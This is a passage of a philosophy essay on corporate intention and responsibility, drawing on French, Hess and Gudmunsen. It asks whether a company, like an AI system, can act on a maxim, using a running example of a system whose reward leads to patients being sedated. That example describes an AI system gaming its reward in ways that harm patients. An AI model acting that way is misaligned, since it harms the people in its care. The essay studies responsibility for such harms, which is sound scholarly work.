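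The company itself might have a maxim. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) describes the philosopher Peter French's argument that a corporation's organisational chart and decision rules combine individuals' intentions and actions into a decision of the corporation. Other philosophers dispute that collectives can be morally responsible. But the law often treats a company as a single agent. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) recommends corporate liability, which falls on the firm rather than its individual employees, as a model for harms that groups of AI agents cause together.

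Showing a company's state of mind takes different evidence than showing a person's. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes an Australian standard called Systems Intentionality, under which a corporation's systems of conduct, policies and practices can show what it intends. Under this standard, an AI company with a poor safety culture and no process for testing its products could count as reckless, even if no individual was at fault. Such practices can look a lot like a maxim. If the robot company skips tests whenever they would delay a launch, and pays bonuses for meeting launch dates, its practice has a circumstance, an action and a fairly clear purpose.

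A company can be reckless with patients without using them. As with the recommender's managers, whether it uses them depends on why it keeps the reward after hospitals report the sedations. If it keeps the reward because sedated patients complain less, sedation is a means to its end. If it keeps the reward only because retraining is expensive, it knowingly lets patients be wronged, but sedation is not a means to any of its ends.

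A sceptic about machines has to be careful with this approach, because a company isn't conscious and has no mind apart from its members' minds. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) cites the philosopher Kendy Hess's argument that corporations act from their own "actional springs", and treats corporations and AI systems as examples of a similar phenomenon. In *Artificial Moral Agency*, Gudmunsen (2023) notes that theorists widely take a functionalist view of group intentions. He argues that if meeting functionalist criteria is enough for a company to have intentions, many AI systems have them too. He adds that designed systems generally aren't responsible for their actions because they lack autonomy, so someone can accept his argument and still hold the designers responsible.

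The sceptic can reply that a company gets its capacity for maxims from its members. Directors can represent a principle, vote on it and turn down a profit because of it, and no component of the robot can do this. This distinction is reasonable when the directors discussed the matter. It is much weaker when the sedations came from rules and incentives that no director ever considered, because the company's maxim then has to come from how its parts work together, as any maxim of the robot's would.
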